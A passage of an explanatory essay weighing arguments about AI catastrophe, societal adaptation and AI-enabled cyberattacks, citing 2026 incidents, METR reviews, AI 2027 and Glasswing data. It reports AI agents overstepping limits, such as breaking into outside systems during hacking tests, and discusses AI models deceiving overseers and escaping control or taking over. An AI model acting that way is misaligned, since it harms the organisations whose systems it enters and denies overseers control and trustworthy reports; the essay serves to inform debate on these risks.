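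The incident matters for Pinker's argument because the agents behaved much like Russell's coffee robot. OpenAI itself calls the attack a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. Critics who say that AI will not harm us because it has no lust for domination now have to explain why lacking that desire would keep us safe, when a system without it can carry out such an attack.

But the attack fell far short of a takeover. The agents were trying to get test answers, and there is no evidence that they sought lasting power. When Stokel-Walker wrote about the attack, Hugging Face had reported that the agents accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and had found no changes to its public models. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), Sharp calls the consequences "exceptionally limited" and accuses safety organisations of overdramatising the attack. OpenAI says its product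 safeguards would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. Carlsmith's fourth claim requires a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and nothing in 2026 came close.

#### Were these isolated accidents?

Anthropic found that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to the internet.

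Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these cases. It found the fourth while collecting material for METR, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is a misleadingly low rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had neither a reason nor an opportunity to break into anything.

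A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a better idea of how a model behaves when it has the opportunity to misbehave. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connection on. In 9 of 43 attempts (21%), the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the products people use would misbehave, but it is much too high to dismiss such behaviour as a fluke.

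In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute, people had asked the models to hack something and had removed protections that would normally be present. In Anthropic's four cases, the models also had false information about where they were. Breaking into the wrong system during a security test is worrying, but less so than doing it during ordinary work. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said that OpenAI's testing was normal and that companies had done the same for years, but that the models were now strong enough for mistakes in a test to reach real systems.

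Better isolation would prevent some of these accidents. Saxe suggested cutting test environments off from the outside world entirely. But Sabin's *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Companies also want agents that can use the internet, because an agent without outside access is of limited use.

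### Why the present risk is probably low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's own models are unlikely to be able to do much serious harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from any such misalignment. A reader can accept the report's conclusion that the risk is low while doubting some of these reasons.

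In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

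METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is useful but less thorough than an investigation with full access to the models and staff.

METR's judgement supports the critics on one important point, that people who say today's AI is about to wipe us out are exaggerating. It gives much less support to the idea that companies know how to control AI. If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, METR's judgement is reassuring only while they stay weak, and companies are spending enormous sums to make them more capable.

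The risk may not stay low for long. METR had greater access for another assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI that speeds up AI research. It again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. How fast capabilities will grow, and whether people can adapt in time, are separate questions.

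### From misbehaviour to takeover

Many critics expect people to notice dangerous behaviour and correct it long before an AI can take over. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" and count it among the three most popular arguments against AI existential risk.

History offers some support for the view that people would restrict dangerous AI. Carlsmith notes that accidents led countries to use less nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. He thinks that early failures by weak AI systems, which he calls "warning shots", would lead to new laws, product recalls and better designs. A frightening enough failure might produce an international ban on certain systems. This is one reason he gave only a 40% chance that trillion-dollar failures would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

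But he also gives reasons not to rely on warnings:

- Recognising a problem is different from solving it. A developer might correct the behaviour that people have seen without changing the tendency that caused it.
- Warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, even if the problem remains.
- Some developers will carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or fear losing to a competitor.

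Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s, yet emissions continued. The comparison is imperfect because an AI that attacked people would be a more immediate and obvious threat than gradual warming. The Hugging Face attack was a smaller test of whether people act on warnings. Agents had been communicating in unintended ways since May and caused an outage in early July, but the break-in still happened. OpenAI did eventually contain the agents and publish a plan to strengthen its security. Correcting failures after they happen is good enough for small ones, but it can't help if a failure is irreversible.

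An AI trying to take over would still face great obstacles. It would need computers, money, factories and people willing to work for it, while other people tried to stop it with AI systems of their own, some of them working as intended. An AI could also be better than any individual human at strategy or hacking without being better than all of humanity and its machines combined. Sharp complains that warnings from AI leaders assume that people would be powerless to intervene, and that criticism is fair for the next few years.

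The obstacles look smaller if people lose control gradually. Carlsmith's argument does not require a single machine to defeat everyone in a war. If companies and armies came to depend on many AI systems that shared the same fault, people could lose power while the systems were still providing useful services. Switching them off would then be as difficult as switching off the electricity grid is now. This route is more plausible than a sudden coup, but it is also slower, which gives people more opportunities to change course. No experiment has yet measured the probability of this step. Carlsmith puts it at 40%, which will seem high or low depending on how much the reader trusts governments to use those opportunities.

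Carlsmith puts 95% on the last claim, that losing power would be an existential catastrophe. He means a loss that humans did not choose and could not undo, which is different from humanity deciding one day to share power with AI. We would have no good reason to expect the result to suit us, even if intelligent machines might run the world better than we do.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one. They used existing research on nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate to assess whether an AI could make each disaster bad enough to kill people everywhere, including in remote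 places.

The team found nuclear war the least convincing route to extinction because it would probably leave survivors. An engineered disease would probably leave survivors too, so an AI would need another way to find and kill the small, isolated groups that escaped it. The team took the climate route seriously. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and enough of them could in principle make the planet uninhabitable. However, producing that much gas would be an enormous industrial project that people could notice and stop.

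The team, which judged extinction very hard to bring about but possible, found that an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over important physical systems, such as factories or weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it or failed to notice
- the ability to survive without humans to maintain it

The last requirement is a serious obstacle today. AI runs on computers, and people supply their electricity, cooling and spare parts. An AI that killed everyone now would soon stop working, so a clever one with long-term goals would have a reason to keep people alive. That protection would weaken if robots ran power stations and chip factories.

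The first requirement may be too strict. Humans have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, by cutting down forests or draining wetlands. An AI with control over most of the world's industry might do the same to us if it had no interest in keeping the planet habitable. RAND's conclusion also depends on what human researchers could imagine, and a superintelligence might think of something they missed. But the same argument could defend almost any disaster story, and even a superintelligence would need materials, energy and time. The study is good evidence that extinction would not follow easily from an AI escaping control, but only moderate evidence about what a far more intelligent system with its own industry could do.

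Extinction is also much harder to cause than mass death. Sharp points out that launching a nuclear weapon takes several people and that banks keep offline backups. Such precautions make particular disasters less likely, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without defeating all of them. A disaster that killed one person in ten, or about 800 million people, would leave more than seven billion survivors. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the median superforecaster thought an AI disaster on at least that scale was about five times as likely as extinction from AI.

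RAND's result therefore counts against the claim that an uncontrolled AI would almost certainly kill everyone. It counts much less against Carlsmith's argument, in which people could permanently lose power but stay alive. An AI with no goals of its own could also still help a person kill many others.

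## Will society have time to adapt?

AI's abilities are growing faster than most organisations can change. Workers, hospitals and courts will probably have years to adjust, because organisations take time to put AI to use. But criminals can misuse a capable model without waiting for other organisations to adopt it, and AI companies can use their own models to build better ones.

### Why a fast invention can have slow effects

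The best-known argument that society will have time to adapt is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

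They separate four stages that people often confuse:

- invention, the development of new AI methods, such as large language models
- innovation, the making of products that use those methods
- adoption, the decision of a person or firm to use such a product
- diffusion, the spread of that use through society

Invention has been very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect each later stage to have its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

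Products that can do damage also need testing in the real world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way, as better driving lets them drive more and collect more data, but this took over two decades because crashes kill people. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two causes of the delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*: developers have to wait for failures they can learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

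A medical program that does well in development may not do as well in hospitals. Researchers found that a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases. Exam results can mislead in the same way. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recall, which language models are good at, and lawyers do much that no exam measures.

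There is disagreement about whether people are adopting AI quickly. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% had a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model. But a computer was expensive, and trying a chatbot once is a smaller change than reorganising one's work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

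### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think people debating superintelligence focus too much on intelligence and too little on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the right comparison is between an AI and people who are using AI themselves. They doubt that AI alone would do much better than such people at most real tasks.

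Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as happening in two steps. An AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and it escapes human control once it has enough power. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect it to gain power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep rising indefinitely, but they would prevent the first step by limiting the AI's power. Engineers already have many ways to do this. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong.

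These methods work only if companies use them even when a rival might gain by skipping them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo did well while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. But a car crash is easy to see and to blame on the manufacturer. They concede that social media went differently, because nobody could clearly trace the harm to the product and regulators were slow. An AI company that hands too much of its research to its own models looks more like the social media case. Their argument also doesn't cover military AI, which the essay leaves out.

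#### Is catastrophe only speculation?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the question. The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense, because astronomers could find out whether it would hit Earth. Nuclear war isn't, because more observation won't reveal whether a war will break out.

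They also think an AI that dangerously misread its instructions would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. In their example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI might instead behave well until it had power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think better AI can also help detect it.

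The asteroid prompted a worldwide alert, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who wants to give speculative risks less priority. It does support the authors' advice to spend more on finding out how large a risk is. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects setting speculative risks apart and giving them low priority.

The paperclip argument assumes that an AI does harm only after deployment and that its makers will catch bad behaviour in tests. The attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test, weakens that argument too. OpenAI contained the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected, but developers can no longer assume that a laboratory is a safe place to discover such failures.

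### The scenario in AI 2027

*AI 2027* appeared two weeks before the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-writers describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models speed up AI research by writing code. That research produces better models, which speed it up further. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In March 2027 the company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and by September the AIs doing its research are making about a year's progress every week.

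The feedback loop avoids most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a new tool, but an AI company can immediately use a new model to help develop the next one. The rest of society then has to deal with the resulting advances all at once.

In the scenario, a memo leaked in October 2027 reveals that OpenBrain's best model is probably misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The reader chooses what happens next, which Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) compares to a "choose your own adventure" book. If the committee carries on out of fear of China, the model builds a successor loyal to itself, which eventually kills everyone. If the committee slows down, researchers isolate the model and replace it with ones whose reasoning they can read.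 Humanity survives and prospers, but a very small group of people controls the most powerful technology in history. *On different worldviews* sums up the scenario as rapid progress followed by extinction, which is true of only one ending.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think this loop would produce superintelligence. They argue that AI also needs real-world data, permission to act and people willing to rely on it, none of which a better design supplies. But they admit in the 2025 guide that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

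### What the two groups agree on

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought them together, wrote the first draft. Much of their agreement depends on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would stop being normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years.

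They also agree that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, that governments need more technical expertise, and that nobody should let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or technology companies. They say that alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also warn that very rapid AI improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret. That warning is a notable concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay had said that risk arises mainly from using AI rather than developing it.

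The remaining dispute is mostly about whether strong AGI is near. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035. These dates are two to four years later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They believe strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, and that controls other than alignment can keep AI safe. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect those controls to fail once AI is superhuman.

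Both groups expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary, so an ordinary year is poor evidence for either. The statement forecast that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. The prediction about scientific discoveries proved wrong within a year.

### How fast is AI improving?

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of an error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). If mathematics counts as science, AI was now making scientific discoveries with very little help.

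A month later Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

These results do little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion, because a computer can check a proof without any real-world testing. In that respect, mathematics is more like chess than medicine. But Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would far outperform humans at relatively few real-world mental tasks, and research mathematics is an important addition to them.

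METR's time horizons measure progress on more practical work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would grow roughly tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

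Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. A 50% success rate is also far too low for most businesses. Suppose that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task. If it completes half of all 27-hour tasks, the longest task it can complete 99% of the time is

27 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.39 hours

or about 23 minutes. This is the gap between capability and reliability that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. But it may not last long. If reliability improved at the same pace, the model would need about six doublings to complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time, which would take 22 months. The assumption of a constant failure rate is crude, and unusual situations may be much harder to master than ordinary ones. Even so, the calculation suggests that unreliability might delay the effects of AI by a few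 years rather than decades. Organisations' own slowness would then have to account for the rest.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether society will have time to adapt matters more than any other question for deciding between the two groups, and the companies give conflicting evidence. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes a February 2026 statement in which OpenAI said that its coding agent was accelerating research across the company. Many of OpenAI's researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier.

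Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that each of its engineers was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be poor judges of how much another model contributed.

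More code does not mean equally fast progress. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of the work of AI research and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole process then becomes

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6

times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up could not exceed about 1.7, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. The limit rises only when AI takes over those tasks as well. This is why the 26% figure deserves more attention than the 90%, although it is also the less reliable of the two.

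Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This looks quite different from the 50% speed-up that *AI 2027* imagined for early 2026.

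Weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI builds them alone. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. And steady progress doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, because research may get harder as a field advances, so that a lab needs more help each year to keep up its pace.

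METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months in March 2025, so its newer, shorter estimate suggests that AI progress has accelerated, though more spending on computers could explain much of the change. AI is clearly helping people build AI. But *AI 2027* also requires each improvement to make the next one come faster without ever larger investment, and nobody has shown that this happens.

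### Which of the essay's predictions have held?

The prediction of slow economic change has held so far. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, because economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. Even the critical essay *AI is not normal technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably "closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

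Software engineering is a harder test, because it has few legal barriers and the most capable AI tools. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software work appeared modest. By June 2026 they were calling its adoption there "exceptionally rapid", so the earlier description is out of date. But in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they still reject the prediction of mass layoffs. They compare the job to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a result that others can rely on. AI has mainly compressed the middle layer.

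Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised the essay on his blog, agrees that the data don't support the idea that AI is causing mass unemployment. One source of data is New York State, which in March 2025 added a question about AI to the notices companies must file before mass layoffs. These notices are imperfect evidence because employers may not want to blame AI, and because the notices don't cover firms that stop hiring.

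Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident that AI research is far from recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. In May 2026 they and three colleagues used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, but they accepted the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. By July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and said people should take that possibility seriously. He still maintained that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone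 out of work.

That qualification is honest, but it weakens the argument considerably, because the campaigners' main worry is that such a break will happen. A government could use a theory that holds until then to predict how AI will affect accountants next year, but not to predict whether the break is coming.

Other predictions remain open. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They later explained that better AI would also improve the human results, because people will use it. If people may use any AI they like, the prediction is almost impossible to disprove, so a fair test would have to limit their tools. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan would also significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal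 assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. METR's results don't show whether such an assistant exists, because a model that fails half of its longest software tasks may or may not be able to run someone's errands.

### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies based on the probability of an AI catastrophe because they think nobody can estimate it. They also think a government should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people dispute. Most of their objections are to what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. They add that restrictions would leave a few companies in control, so one flaw in a popular model could affect everyone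 who relied on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Some of the measures they suggest would help regardless of who is right about superintelligence, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for critical infrastructure. Others involve trade-offs, such as releasing open-weight models, which spreads power and gives defenders better tools but would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. They acknowledge this conflict, and advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course.

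Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not of the danger, and thought the risks might justify stopping companies from selling some products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion can therefore make AI more dangerous, because a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a school or hospital may need years to start using the same technology to defend itself.

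Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions can give society only a few more months to adapt, because open-weight models are never far behind the best closed ones. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict, they say, because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They also recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, but encryption later became the basis of online banking.

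But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them, and the authors accept that testing models before release could provide such time, so restriction and resilience can work together. Their case for resilience doesn't extend to extinction or a permanent loss of control, because no society can recover from either. They make a good case for resilience against smaller disasters, but somebody has to pay for it and organise it. By their own account, governments' efforts so far have been "underwhelming", and many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

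## How dangerous are AI-enabled cyberattacks?

AI has made cyberattacks cheaper and more common, and it finds weaknesses in software faster than people repair them. So far the known harm is mostly stolen data, interrupted services and lost money. A single severe attack could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but there is little evidence that hackers could kill millions of people, with or without AI.

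### Why cheaper attacks reach more victims

Nearly all software contains mistakes. Security researchers call a mistake a vulnerability if it lets an outsider read data or take control. Finding one used to require a skilled person and a lot of time. On one academic benchmark, language models found fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). This skill is equally useful to criminals breaking into software and programmers securing it.

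Lower costs change who is worth attacking. Suppose that a criminal has a 5% chance of breaking into a small clinic and would make $2,000 by doing so. The attempt is then worth, on average,

0.05 × 2,000 = $100

AI agents could expose more places to cyberattacks even if they are no better at hacking than human experts. A criminal who would leave a clinic alone if hacking it took $500 of an expert's time would target it if an agent could do the work for $20. The same is true of thousands of places like it.

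Defenders also save money on searching, but they have more to do afterwards. Somebody has to confirm that a flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. A criminal loses little if an agent makes a mistake on somebody else's network, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own systems might shut down something its patients need.

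David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Defenders could fare better in the long term, because a patch protects everyone who installs it and attackers then have to find another way in. That depends on whether patches keep up with the flaws in new software, much of which AI now writes.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

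In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software built for authorised security tests with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

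Japan's figures suggest a steep increase in breaches by unauthorised access. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of them in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Observers suspect that AI played a part in many of these breaches, but the figures don't show how many involved AI or how much harm each one did.

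The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. The title is misleading because the Trump administration has told agencies to write "super intelligence" when they mean AI. The notice also counts government and the police as "critical infrastructure", so the warning doesn't mean that hackers cut power to cities. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that the bureau named no victims, gave no number of incidents and described attacks in which people still chose the targets.

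Widespread technology failures in the United States a few weeks earlier had added to fears of a larger campaign. Officials attributed most of the failures to technical faults, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). But CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure.

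Critics can find support in the NCSC's account. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier. This is strong evidence that AI has not made defence impossible, but it is less reassuring for organisations that have neglected their defences for years because nobody thought them worth attacking.

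Another reassuring figure needs more care. By mid-November people had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Most of the new discoveries are evidently of little use to criminals. But if the share stays the same and the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too:

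0.014 × 50,000 = 700

0.014 × 100,000 = 1,400

Even this number is a poor measure of harm, because criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

Official warnings became more urgent during the autumn. On 3 November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had not yet seen exploitation of vulnerabilities increase in line with their discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency announced the marked rise three weeks later, and in December it published the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

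### Thousands of flaws waiting for repair

The clearest public record of slow repairs comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the counts:

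| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings that Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Confirmed as real and unique | 5,276 |
| Confirmed, reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Confirmed, not yet reported | 193 |
| Confirmed and marked fixed | 217 |

By this count, the people who maintain each program had fixed about 4% of the confirmed flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 in the two months to November, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15.

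The true record is somewhat better than Garrity's count. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared that count with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 repaired flaws, about 12% of the 5,087 reported. The dashboard includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report, but it leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and had some interest in a harsh verdict, but most of the reported flaws remain open even by the dashboard's higher figure.

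Not all of these findings are dangerous. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. False alarms take up the time of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

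Garrity also tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. He takes this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but Anthropic tells maintainers about a flaw before it tells the public, so we would also expect few attacks if the project were working.

Organizations can fix security flaws much faster when they have money and control over the software. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Some were probably trivial, but the company could assign staff to the work and didn't have to persuade 680 separate projects to do it.

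The time available for repairs is shrinking. Anthropic has given maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the deadlines are shorter because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. A shorter deadline warns users sooner, but it also puts more pressure on maintainers who were already behind. A published repair protects only those who install it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's, the credit-rating company, had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

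### Can a developer remove a model's hacking skills?

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and block an attacker's account. It can't do this with an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, so some developers try to make the model less useful to attackers before they release it.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), so the filtering eliminated about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

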